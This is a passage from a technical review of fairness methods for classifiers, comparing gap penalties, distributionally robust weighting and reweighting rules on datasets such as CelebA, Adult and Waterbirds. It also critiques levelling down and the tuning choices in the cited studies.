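Hänel and colleagues suggest choosing $\lambda$ by starting with a small value and raising it until accuracy drops noticeably. When they compared ethnic groups in UTKFace, each tenfold increase in $\lambda$ narrowed the gap and lowered accuracy by roughly constant amounts.

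### Several attributes at once

Groups multiply when a developer considers gender, ethnicity and age together, and comparing every pair becomes unwieldy. Monnier, George and colleagues, in *MIFair*, use a single number for all groups, the mutual information between the group $A$ and a quantity $B$ that should not depend on it:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when $A$ and $B$ are independent. If two groups of equal size receive a positive prediction 90% and 70% of the time, the mutual information between group and prediction is 0.032. The penalty targets demographic parity if $B$ is the prediction, equal opportunity if $B$ is the prediction restricted to images that truly have the label, and equal accuracy if $B$ records only whether the prediction is right. Hänel and colleagues also tried mutual information for demographic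 parity and equalized odds. MIFair adds equal accuracy and tests groups that combine several attributes.

Monnier and colleagues also estimate the penalty from batches, and note that each batch must be large and include people from every group. This is difficult in CelebA, where women labelled "chubby" are hundreds of times rarer than other women. In one test, a network classified hair as blond, brown or black, with gender and the "chubby" label defining four groups. The strongest demographic parity penalty cut the mutual information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%.

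Most of the tests used Adult, a table of census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. The equal opportunity penalty worked less well there than the others because it uses only the high earners, about a quarter of the records. Penalising differences in accuracy closed the accuracy gaps between eight groups but widened the equal opportunity gaps.

Monnier and colleagues also compared MIFair with an earlier penalty on Adult and concluded that MIFair kept much more accuracy. They matched settings by relative strength, which may not mean the same thing for two different penalties. They measured unfairness as the sum, over groups, of the distance between the group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate. At its strongest reported setting, MIFair reached 78.8% accuracy with an unfairness of 0.191, while the earlier method, at a milder setting, reached 76.0%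 with an unfairness of 0.021. Neither result is impressive, because, as Jung and colleagues point out, a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right for 75.2% of the people in Adult and has no gap.

### The same penalty as a set of weights

A gap penalty and a weighted loss look like different remedies, but for two groups they are closely related. Let groups a and b make up shares $p_a$ and $p_b$ of the training images, with average losses $L_a$ and $L_b$. Penalising the gap between these losses gives

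$$p_a L_a + p_b L_b + \lambda\, |L_a - L_b|$$

If group a has the larger loss, the absolute value is just $L_a - L_b$, and collecting terms gives

$$(p_a + \lambda)\,L_a + (p_b - \lambda)\,L_b$$

The gradient is therefore the same as that of a loss with group weights $p_a + \lambda$ and $p_b - \lambda$. The penalty moves $\lambda$ of the weight from the group with the smaller loss to the group with the larger one.

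Suppose group a has 20% of the images and the larger loss. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so each image from group a counts 1.5 times as much as before and each image from group b 0.875 times as much. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the two groups have equal weight. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the weights are 1.1 and −0.1, and the negative weight means training pushes the loss on group b up. Group b's weight is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds $p_b$, so a much smaller $\lambda$ is enough if the group with the smaller loss also has fewer images. If group b had only 20% of the images, any $\lambda$ above 0.2 would make its weight negative.

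Unlike weights based on group size, these weights depend on which group currently has the larger loss. If group b's loss rises above group a's, the extra weight moves to group b at once, so training can oscillate when the losses are nearly equal. Squaring the gap avoids this sudden switch, because the weight that moves is then $2\lambda(L_a - L_b)$. At $\lambda = 1$, a gap of 0.2 moves a weight of 0.4, and a gap of 0.02 moves only 0.04.

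The penalty is exactly equivalent to reweighting only if it compares the same losses that the ordinary term averages. The equal opportunity penalty that Zietlow and colleagues tested instead compares average probabilities, and only for images that have the label, but it has a similar effect. In the blond hair example, it pushes the average probability for blond women down as strongly as it pushes the average for blond men up.

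### A worst case over group weights

With more than two groups, the variance of the group losses can stand in for the many gaps between them. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, had earlier linked group gaps to the variance of the loss across individuals. For any group $g$ that makes up a share $p_g$ of the population,

$$|L_g - L| \le \sqrt{\text{Var}(\ell)/p_g}$$

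where $L$ is the average loss of the population. A developer can therefore limit the gaps without knowing anyone's group. The guarantee is weak for small groups, however. If the standard deviation of the loss is 0.1, a group with a quarter of the population can lie at most 0.2 above the average, but a group with 1% of it can lie up to 1.0 above. In experiments with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on tables of data about people and communities, Khani and colleagues halved the variance of the loss with only a small increase in its average.

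Jung and colleagues used the variance between groups to connect gap penalties with reweighting for any number of groups. Their method, FairDRO, builds on distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a network for the worst case within a set of possible weightings of the data. Take $m$ groups with losses $L_a$ and average $\bar{L}$. The weights $q_a$ must add up to 1 and stay within a certain distance of equal weights:

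$$m \sum_a \Bigl(q_a - \frac{1}{m}\Bigr)^2 \le r$$

The radius $r$ controls how unequal the weights can be. They can also be negative. The worst case over all such weights is then

$$\max_q \sum_a q_a L_a = \bar{L} + \sqrt{r\,\text{Var}(L)}$$

where the variance is taken over the $m$ group losses. The left side is a reweighted loss and the right side is an ordinary loss, balanced across groups, plus a penalty.

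The proof is short. Write $q_a = 1/m + v_a$. Since the $v_a$ add up to zero, the weighted loss equals $\bar{L} + \sum_a v_a(L_a - \bar{L})$. The squares of the $v_a$ add up to at most $r/m$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum is at most $\sqrt{r\,\text{Var}(L)}$. It reaches this limit when the $v_a$ are proportional to the groups' distances from the average, which also gives a formula for the worst-case weights:

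$$q_a = \frac{1}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{r}{m}} \cdot \frac{L_a - \bar{L}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (L_b - \bar{L})^2}}$$

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.30 and 0.10. The average is 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.10, and the weights are $0.5 \pm 0.5\sqrt{r}$.

| Radius $r$ | Weight of the group with loss 0.30 | Weight of the group with loss 0.10 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
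| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.40 |

At $r = 1$, only the worse group counts, which is also the aim of Group DRO, used by Sagawa and colleagues on Waterbirds. When $r > 1$, the better group's weight is negative. For two groups, the penalty equals $0.5\sqrt{r}\,|L_a - L_b|$, so this is the earlier result with equal shares and $\lambda = 0.5\sqrt{r}$. With $m$ groups, no weight can be negative if $r \le 1/(m-1)$.

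FairDRO applies this separately to each true class and averages the results, because Jung and colleagues want to reduce the difference of conditional accuracy, which compares groups within each class. If the loss simply counts errors, the variance within a class is zero exactly when the largest accuracy gap is zero. But the two are not proportional when there are more than two groups. Error rates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 have the same largest gap as 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, but a smaller standard deviation, 0.087 instead of 0.1. (Jung and colleagues also print the conversion factor upside down. They put it at $\sqrt{2}$ or more, but for two groups it is one half.)

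FairDRO's training procedure avoids some of the noise that affects batch penalties. It draws equal numbers of images from every combination of class and group, so no combination is missing from a batch for long. It updates the network with cross-entropy, which is differentiable, but calculates the weights from actual errors over the whole training set, once per pass through the data. The new weights blend the previous ones with the worst-case formula, whose share shrinks steadily to almost nothing by the end of training. Without this smoothing, the weights swung back and forth on COMPAS, a table of criminal records used to predict reoffending, and the final gap was 5.50 points instead of 5.20.

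To test whether reweighting itself helped, Jung and colleagues also penalised the gap and the variance directly, using cross-entropy in place of error counts. Besides UTKFace, Adult and COMPAS, they used CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. The table gives the smallest difference of conditional accuracy that each method achieved while keeping at least 95% of the original accuracy. Differences are in percentage points, and the accuracy is in brackets as a percentage.

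| Dataset | No penalty | Gap penalised directly | Variance penalised directly | FairDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.83 (82.0) | 4.86 (80.5) | 4.62 (80.1) | 1.99 (79.2) |
| COMPAS | 14.51 (63.3) | 8.55 (62.2) | 9.74 (62.0) | 5.20 (62.0) |
| UTKFace | 19.42 (78.8) | 17.58 (79.2) | 12.33 (77.3) | 14.25 (79.5) |
| CivilComments | 12.24 (78.1) | 9.79 (78.1) | Training failed | 7.07 (77.7) |

FairDRO left a smaller gap than the direct gap penalty on all four datasets. On UTKFace, the only image dataset in this comparison, the direct variance penalty left the smallest gap, though at lower accuracy. When Jung and colleagues used one set of weights for all combinations of class and group on UTKFace, instead of treating each class separately, the gap was 20.75 points, larger than with no penalty.

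These results do not show that a reweighted loss is better in principle than a penalty, since the equation shows that the two are equal. FairDRO also differs from the direct penalties because it calculates its weights from real errors over all the training data and smooths those weights. Any of these differences could explain the results.

### Closing a gap by making a group worse

A gap can shrink because the worse-off group improves or because the better-off group deteriorates. Critics in law and philosophy call the second outcome levelling down. A gap penalty can favour levelling down if $\lambda$ is large enough. Take two groups of equal size with losses of 0.30 and 0.10, and set $\lambda = 0.8$. The penalised loss is 0.20 + 0.16, or 0.36. A second classifier with a loss of 0.32 on both groups is worse for both, but its penalised loss is 0.32, so minimising the penalised loss would select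 it. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the first classifier would be selected instead, because its penalised loss falls to 0.28. As long as both groups' weights stay positive, making both groups worse always raises the penalised loss.

Jung and colleagues present negative weights as an advantage because they penalise the more accurate group more aggressively. On Adult, FairDRO reduced the gap from 6.83 to 1.99 points, but worst-group accuracy also fell, from 76.86% to 75.60%. Worst-group accuracy rose on the other three datasets. Jung and colleagues also tested a version without negative weights. Its worst-group accuracy was at least as high as FairDRO's on all four datasets, and on CivilComments it was 67.24% compared with 62.85%. Its gap was larger than FairDRO's on three datasets but smaller on UTKFace, at 13.75 points compared with 14.25.

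Zietlow and colleagues looked for levelling down in image classifiers. They trained a separate network for each CelebA attribute, with men and women as the groups, and averaged the results over 13 attributes whose labels are about equally reliable for both groups, such as smiling and eyeglasses. They reported each method's results from the point in training when accuracy on the worse group was highest, so a poorly chosen stopping point cannot explain a fall in that accuracy. They also tested a weighting method in a network that predicts all the attributes at once. The table shows the results of both experiments in percent, with the equal opportunity gap in percentage points.

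| Measure | Separate networks, no penalty | Separate networks, gap penalty | One network, no weights | One network, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 92.47 | 91.05 | 91.79 | 91.45 |
| Accuracy, better group | 94.46 | 94.42 | 93.66 | 93.35 |
| Accuracy, worse group | 90.14 | 87.86 | 89.52 | 89.06 |
| True positive rate, better group | 73.88 | 56.11 | 72.29 | 67.41 |
| True positive rate, worse group | 61.34 | 52.34 | 57.09 | 59.74 |
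| Equal opportunity gap | 12.54 | 3.77 | 15.20 | 7.67 |

The penalty cut the equal opportunity gap by more than two thirds, but the true positive rate fell by 9 points in the worse group and by nearly 18 in the better one. The accuracy gap grew from 4.3 to 6.6 points because almost all the loss of accuracy was in the worse group. Someone who saw only the smaller equal opportunity gap and the 1.4-point drop in overall accuracy would conclude that the classifier had become much fairer.

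Weighting did less harm than the gap penalty. Both groups lost a little accuracy, consistent with the point Zietlow and colleagues stress, that existing methods made accuracy worse for the disadvantaged group. But weighting raised that group's true positive rate, which equal opportunity compares, by 2.7 points, while the gap penalty did not raise it.

Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to networks large enough to fit their training images almost perfectly. Such a network makes almost no training errors in any group, so a penalty on the gap in training errors has little to correct. The gap on new images depends on how well the network generalises to each group, which the penalty does not measure. The penalty can still narrow that gap by disrupting training, since a network that guesses at random does equally badly on every group. In smaller models, which make many errors on their training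 images, the gap in training errors is a better guide to the gap on new images.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a common result of enforcing equality while preserving accuracy. A classifier is least certain about borderline cases, so changing its decisions on them reduces accuracy the least. Equalising rates with the smallest loss of accuracy therefore means changing borderline decisions in both groups, in favour of the group with the lower rate and against the other. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing decisions the classifier is more certain about.

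Mittelstadt and colleagues checked this in practice by running the introductory examples of two popular software packages for fair machine learning. With Fairlearn, they trained decision trees on the Adult dataset and enforced three criteria in turn. With AI Fairness 360, they reweighted German credit records before training. In each case, the gap closed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. The tests used tables instead of images, and Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether the losses were avoidable.

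The main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it detects 70% of future cancers in Black patients and 90% in white patients. Developers could first lower the threshold for Black patients until the system detects 80%, though this would cause more false alarms. If lowering it further would cause too many, they could still equalise the rates by reducing detection in white patients to 80%. The system would then miss ten more cancers for every 100 white patients who develop the disease, and no Black patient would benefit.

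### Improving the worst group instead

One response is to train for the worst-performing group instead of penalising the gap, so that harming the better-off group doesn't lower the loss. Group DRO does this, as does FairDRO with two groups and $r = 1$. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a related rule that every group must reach a minimum rate, such as 80% of cancers detected.

They tested minimum rates on the Adult dataset by adjusting the decision threshold for each group after training. In one setting, women's rate of positive predictions rose to match men's, which stayed the same. Overall accuracy was lower than with standard methods at the same degree of equality. They plotted the curves for the training data because the test results were noisier, so it is less certain how well the thresholds work for new people.

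A minimum rate can also be too easy to reach, because a classifier that predicts cancer for everyone detects every case in every group. Zietlow and colleagues warn that the worst group's true positive rate has the same problem. They prefer the worst group's accuracy, which also counts false alarms as errors.

A method can raise the worst group's accuracy and still widen the gap between groups. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to create extra, varied training images, especially for whichever group was doing worse. This raised the worse group's accuracy slightly, from 90.14% to 90.36%, and no earlier method in their comparison raised it. But the equal opportunity gap grew from 12.54 to 14.28 points, and the worse group's true positive rate fell from 61.34% to 59.78%.

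Both works therefore object to reports that give only the overall accuracy and a gap. Zietlow and colleagues recommend evaluating the error of the worst-performing group and collecting more data for that group where possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a single difference does not show which groups gained and which lost. Readers need each group's error rates before and after the change to tell whether the gap closed because the worse-performing group improved or because the better-performing group got worse.

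### When some loss may be acceptable

Making the better-off group worse off is easier to defend if it lets the other group gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only when it helps nobody. They mention a health authority that can screen only a fixed share of the population, so screening more people from one group means screening fewer from another. Their legal example is college sport in the United States, where men's teams have long received far more money than women's. Few colleges could afford to fund every team at the level of their best-funded men's teams, so equality may require cutting some budgets.

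A temporary loss can also put pressure on whoever can fix the problem. When a lawsuit sought to block same-sex marriage in Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the law. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce a model's performance for its largest group of customers, so that a company cannot profitably release it until it works for everyone. They don't think such arguments often apply in machine learning, because developers rarely choose levelling down for a reason and usually don't notice they are doing it.

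Monnier and colleagues argue instead that if the data are biased, a model that fits them less closely may be better. This is plausible for income, where the records may reflect past discrimination, but less convincing for most image labels. If a photograph shows a woman on skis, a classifier that stops detecting the skis has made another mistake. Correct labels are not limited in number either, so detecting skis in more pictures of women does not require missing them in pictures of men.

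## Choosing the weights

A weighted loss needs a rule for setting each image's weight. The simplest rules use only the number of images in each group. Others adjust the weights during training based on the network's errors, or search for weights that lead to a good result after training. Rules that use more information can respond to more kinds of disparity, but they have more settings to tune.

### Weights from counts

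Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs for training a classifier to recognise smiles. Half show women, of whom 80% smile, and half show men, of whom 40% smile. The classifier can lower its loss by treating a woman's face as evidence of a smile.

Kamiran and Calders (2012) proposed a weight that removes this association from the training data. For an image from group $a$ with label $y$, it is

$$w = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

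An image's weight is the share of images that would combine its group and label if the two were independent, divided by the actual share. Suppose half of 1,000 people are women and 60% of all the people smile. Independence would give 300 smiling women, but there are 400, so each gets a weight of 300/400, or 0.75.

Inverse-frequency weighting gives every combination of group and label the same total weight. With $N$ images and four combinations, each image in a combination of $n$ images has weight $N/(4n)$.

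| Images | Number | Kamiran and Calders' weight | Weighted total | Inverse-frequency weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women smiling | 400 | 0.75 | 300 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Women not smiling | 100 | 2 | 200 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Men smiling | 200 | 1.5 | 300 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Men not smiling | 300 | 0.67 | 200 | 0.83 | 250 |

Both rules make smiling equally common among women and men in the weighted data. Kamiran and Calders' weight keeps the overall share of smiles at 60%, while the inverse-frequency weight lowers it to 50%. A network trained with inverse-frequency weights will therefore tend to predict fewer smiles unless the developer adjusts the threshold.

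The rules differ more when a group is rare but has the usual mix of labels. In a dataset of 900 women and 100 men, where 60% of each group are smiling, Kamiran and Calders' weight is 1 for everyone. The inverse-frequency weight is 6.25 for a man who is not smiling and 0.46 for a smiling woman.

In real datasets the weights can become extreme. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) reports that CelebA's 162,770 training images include 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men. Kamiran and Calders' weight is 7.3 for blond men and 0.62 for blond women. The inverse-frequency weight is 29 for blond men and 1.8 for blond women, so it increases the influence of blond women on the loss, while Kamiran and Calders' weight reduces it.

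A few heavily weighted images make training noisy. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which equals the number of images when all weights are equal. With inverse-frequency weights, CelebA's effective sample size is only about 20,000. Developers can limit the problem by clipping, which replaces every weight above some maximum with that maximum. Clipping at 10 raises the effective sample size to about 71,000 but reduces blond men's share of the total weight from 25% to 10%.

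Reweighting also has a limited effect on measured accuracy. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, prove that a yes-or-no classifier's error rates on the weighted and unweighted data can differ by at most the share of weight moved. In the smile example, both rules move a fifth of the weight, so a classifier that is right on 85% of the weighted data is right on at least 65% of the original data. The actual difference is usually much smaller than this limit.

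### Weights that follow the errors

Weights based on counts stay the same throughout training. Several other rules adjust the weights as the losses or errors change.

Group DRO, which trains for the worst-performing group, keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and updates it after each batch:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Here $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size. The network then takes a training step on the loss weighted by $q_g$. Changes to the weights accumulate over training. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a constant difference of 0.5 between two groups' losses, the ratio of their weights grows by only 0.5% per step, but almost 150-fold over 1,000 steps. FairDRO's formula, by contrast, depends only on the current errors.

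FairBatch, by Roh, Lee and colleagues (2021), changes how often the network sees each group. For equal opportunity, it controls the share $s$ of each batch's smiling faces that show men. After each pass through the data, it compares the average losses on smiling men and smiling women:

$$s \leftarrow \begin{cases} s + \alpha & \text{if the loss is higher for smiling men} \\ s - \alpha & \text{if the loss is higher for smiling women} \end{cases}$$

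On average, drawing an image twice as often has the same effect as doubling its weight. FairBatch brings the groups' losses closer together, whereas Group DRO is designed to minimize the highest group loss.

Label Bias Correction, from *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* by Jiang and Nachum (2020), uses the classifier's decisions. It keeps a coefficient $c_a$ for each group, starting at zero. After training a classifier, it measures how far the group's rate lies above the overall rate, trains again with new weights, and repeats:

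$$c_a \leftarrow c_a - \alpha\,(\text{rate}_a - \text{rate}), \qquad w = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{c_a}}{1+e^{c_a}} & \text{if } y=1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{1+e^{c_a}} & \text{if } y=0 \end{cases}$$

For equal opportunity, the rate is the true positive rate. If the classifier detects too few of men's smiles, $c_a$ rises for men. At $c_a = 1$, a smiling man has a weight of 0.73 and an unsmiling man 0.27. The network then predicts more smiles for men, which can also cause more false positives. Jiang and Nachum assume that the recorded labels are a biased version of unobserved fair labels. This assumption suits records of past decisions better than photographs in which anyone can see whether a person is smiling.

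All three rules require a group label for each training image, but Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues (2021), does not. It trains a first network for a limited time, collects the images that this network misclassifies into an error set, and trains a second network from scratch with more weight on those images. Stopping the first network too early puts almost every image in the error set, while training it for too long leaves the set nearly empty. Unlike the error-targeted loss of Zhong and colleagues, Just Train Twice includes every kind of error and does not change the set once the second training begins.

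Qiu and colleagues describe the extra weight in two inconsistent ways. They say the method repeats each misclassified image several times, so with a factor of 20 such an image counts 20 times as much as a correctly classified one. But their formula averages the losses of the misclassified and correctly classified images separately before applying the factor. If the first network misclassified 5 of 100 images, each of those 5 would then count 380 times as much as a correctly classified one.

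### The limits of a first model's outputs

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), the method that Qiu and colleagues propose, also uses a first network's mistakes but needs much less extra training. It trains a network in the ordinary way on 80% of the training images, then keeps everything except the last layer fixed. It retrains that layer on the other 20%, with weights

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}$$

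where $\hat{p}_i$ is the first network's probability for the correct class and $n_{y_i}$ is the number of images of that class in the 20%. The split matters because a large network makes too few mistakes on its own training images to reveal which groups it handles badly.

At $\gamma = 0$, the weights only balance the classes. At $\gamma = 4$, an image with a probability of 0.1 counts 30 times as much as an image of the same class with a probability of 0.95. Clipping is unnecessary because the weights of two images of the same class differ by a factor of at most $e^\gamma$, which is about 55 at $\gamma = 4$.

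On Waterbirds, this brings the groups close to balance without using group labels. Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the images, but at $\gamma = 4.4$ they get 31% of the weight. On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ comes close to balancing the groups. Either blond men get too little weight, or blond women get so much that accuracy falls for women with other hair colours.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether a better formula could solve this. They trained a small neural network to set the weights so that all four groups had the same total weight, using only the first model's outputs and the image's class label. The network could not balance the groups in CelebA either. Because they tested only one network and one training procedure, the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that no formula using these inputs could do so.

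The likely reason is that such a rule cannot distinguish many blond women from blond men. Suppose the first model misclassifies half the blond men and a tenth of the blond women, or about 690 men and 2,290 women. Even if the rule gave all other images zero weight, men would have only 23% of the weight in the blond class. A rule can do better only if some range of outputs contains almost exclusively men.

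Retraining the last layer with weights that did balance the groups gave 86% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 82% for AFR. Knowing each image's group therefore raised worst-group accuracy by about four points.

### Learning the weights

A developer can also treat the weights as something to learn. This leads to a two-level optimisation:

$$\min_w\; R\bigl(\theta^*(w)\bigr) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

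The inner level trains a network with parameters $\theta$ on the weighted images. The outer level evaluates the trained network with an objective $R$, such as the worst group's loss on held-out images, and changes the weights to improve $R$. Using held-out images keeps $R$ informative even when the network fits its training images perfectly.

Training a new network for every change of weights would take too long, so many methods look only one training step ahead. If the network takes a step of size $\eta$, the held-out objective changes by approximately

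$$-\eta \sum_i w_i\, \nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla R$$

An image should get more weight if the training step that reduces its loss would also reduce the held-out objective. A mislabeled image will often get less weight, because the step that reduces its loss would tend to increase that objective.

In *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting*, Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues (2024) use a simpler kind of weight, which either includes an image or leaves it out. They give each image a probability of inclusion, draw a random subset, train a network on it and measure the outer objective. They then shift the probabilities towards subsets that give a lower objective. In the end, most probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

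The outer objective uses the training data. This is only partly circular, because on CelebA the inner network was trained on a selected 10,000 of about 82,000 training images, so most of the images in the outer objective were not used to train it. The objective targets sufficiency instead of equalized odds. Sufficiency requires that, among people who receive the same prediction, the share who truly have the label is the same in each group. The two conditions generally conflict if the label is more common in one group.

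On CelebA, the gap in sufficiency fell from 0.210 to 0.045, while accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%. The share of weight on blond men rose from below 1% to about 20%, although the method did not require equal groups. Zhao and colleagues present the lack of a fairness setting as an advantage, but they still had to choose how many images to keep, and their outer objective includes a penalty whose strength is another setting.

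### Missing or continuous group labels

When the relevant groups are unknown, a second network can search for them. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) introduces DebiAN, which alternates between training two networks. A "discoverer" splits images of the same class into two groups so that the classifier does much better on one than on the other. The classifier then trains with more weight on the group where it does worse.

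Let $d_i$ be the discoverer's probability that image $i$ belongs to group 1, and $p_i$ the classifier's probability for the correct class. The classifier's average probabilities in the two groups are

$$\bar{P}_1 = \frac{\sum d_i p_i}{\sum d_i}, \qquad \bar{P}_0 = \frac{\sum (1-d_i)\, p_i}{\sum (1-d_i)}$$

The discoverer minimises $-\log|\bar{P}_1 - \bar{P}_0|$ plus a penalty for unequal group sizes. Without the penalty, it could put every image in one group. If the classifier does better on group 1, image $i$ gets a weight of $1 + (1-d_i)$. Otherwise, it gets a weight of $1 + d_i$.

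Suppose the classifier gives four images of smiling women probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. If the discoverer puts the first two in group 1, the group averages are 0.85 and 0.35, and the last two images get twice the weight of the first two. No image can count more than twice as much as another, so the correction is mild compared with inverse-frequency weights on CelebA.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty makes it harder to find a small group, which is often the group that needs help. The loss also doesn't require the groups to correspond to a recognisable attribute. If the groups are equal in size, the best division separates the images with high probabilities from those with low ones, so DebiAN would behave much like a rule based on the classifier's errors.

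For skin tone, the difficulty is that any division into groups is partly arbitrary. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, therefore measure it on a continuous scale. For each photograph, they compute the distribution of an angle derived from the lightness and colour of the skin pixels. They then measure the distance $d$ between that distribution and a typical one for the training set, and estimate how common each distance is. If $f(d)$ is this density, the weight is

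$$w(d) = 1 - \frac{f(d) - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

Images at the rarest distance from the typical skin tone get a weight of 1, and those at the most common distance get 0, so the latter have no influence on training. The distance also does not always distinguish darker from lighter skin, because a very pale tone and a moderately dark one can be equally far from the typical tone and get the same weight.

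Paxton and colleagues tried eleven distance measures on three networks and calculated how strongly accuracy correlated with the number of training images with similar skin. By their own figures, this correlation became weaker in 14 of the 33 combinations and stronger in 18, although they conclude that their weights consistently reduced it. The evaluation also provides little evidence about the people the method is most meant to help, because only 16 of its 1,980 images show the two darkest of six skin types. Four of those show the darkest type, so an accuracy of 25% or 75% for that type means one or three correct answers.

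Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, use a small validation set with group labels to weight training images that have no group labels. They first build a reference set made up mainly or entirely of images from the minority groups. Optimal transport then moves the weight of the training set onto the reference set with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for moving weight between two images is larger the more their features differ, and weight can only move between images with the same class label.

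This calculation gives each training image a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if the image had more weight. The weights are

$$w_i \propto e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes them more unequal. Images that resemble the reference set get more weight. On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land. A photograph of a waterbird against a mixture of land and water also got more weight than one on open water, although both belong to the same group.

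Comparing images by their features also helps when labels are wrong. Rules based on errors give mislabelled images extra weight. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird, however, may look unlike the waterbirds in the reference set, and optimal transport then gives it less weight. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.3% with their method, from 88.3% to 52.9% with AFR and from 90.6% to 52.2% with Group DRO. The validation labels stayed correct, which gave their method a reliable reference. They leave open what to do when a group is missing from the validation set.

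### Tuning the strength

Almost every rule has at least one setting that determines how far the weights depart from equality.

| Rule | What sets the weights | Group labels needed for training images? | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiran and Calders, inverse frequency | Counts | Yes | Maximum weight |
| Group DRO | Current losses | Yes | Step size |
| FairBatch | Current losses | Yes | Step size |
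| Label Bias Correction | Decisions after each full training | Yes | Step size, number of rounds |
| Just Train Twice | A first network's errors | No | Length of first training, extra weight |
| AFR | A first network's probabilities | No | $\gamma$ |
| Two-level selection (Zhao and colleagues) | The result of training on each subset | Yes | Number of images kept |
| DebiAN | Groups guessed by a second network | No | None for the range of weights |
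| Skin-tone weights | How common a skin tone is | No, but skin tone must be measured | Distance measure |
| Optimal transport | Similarity to validation images | No | $\tau$, make-up of the reference set |

For the error-targeted loss, Zhong and colleagues chose the mixing parameter $\rho$ by training once with each of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Among the values that reduced the targeted error by at least 25% from the original network, they took the one that gave the highest accuracy. If none did, they took the one with the highest accuracy among those that did not increase the error, and if every value increased it, they took the one with the highest accuracy overall. They sometimes kept another value as well if it beat the original network on both accuracy and error. They then trained five more times with each value they had kept.

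This rule tends to select a mild correction. For man, woman and skis in COCO with gender labels, every value of $\rho$ passed the 25% test. The rule selected 0.9 for its mAP of 0.6707, although that value reduced the disparity least, from 0.2521 to 0.1501. At $\rho = 0.3$, the disparity was 0.0875 and the mAP was 0.6700. Many developers would accept that 0.0007 loss in mAP, so the main results for this triplet understate what the method can do.

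The rule can also select a useless classifier. The table shows the tuning runs for MobileNetV2, a compact network, on the disparity between dogs and cats with respect to birds in CIFAR-10.

| Setting | Accuracy | Confusion disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.2% | 0.042 |
| $\rho = 0.9$ | 93.2% | 0.051 |
| $\rho = 0.7$ | 87.9% | 0.101 |
| $\rho = 0.5$ | 83.0% | 0.105 |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 72.6% | 0.124 |
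| $\rho = 0.1$ | 34.5% | 0.032 |

None of the values reduced the disparity by 25%, and only $\rho = 0.1$ reduced it at all. The rule therefore selected this value, although the resulting network was wrong on about two thirds of the images. The small improvement was an accident, because the disparity averaged 0.092 over the five further runs, more than twice the original. Elsewhere, Zhong and colleagues count a repair as successful only if accuracy falls by no more than 1%, but they did not include this limit in the selection rule.

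If the classifier had to keep at least 95% of its original accuracy, as Jung and colleagues require, $\rho = 0.9$ would be the only choice for MobileNetV2, and it would be immediately clear that the method had not worked. For man, woman and skis, $\rho = 0.3$ gives the smallest disparity within that limit.

Zhong and colleagues also appear to have used the same images for tuning and for their final results. They describe a training set and one evaluation set for each dataset, but no separate set for tuning. Output scaling involves no training, so it gives identical results whenever it runs on the same images, and its figures in the tuning tables match those in the final results. For example, both show an accuracy of 86.54% and a cat–dog confusion of 0.071 for one CIFAR-10 network.

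Choosing a setting on the test images makes the results look somewhat better than they would be on new images. The five further runs reduce the influence of a lucky training run, but they don't correct for a setting that happens to suit these test images. This matters most for CIFAR-100, which has only 100 test images per class. The original confusion of 0.155 between girls and women comes from 31 mistakes on 200 images, so eight fewer mistakes are enough to pass the 25% test.

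### Why validation images need group labels

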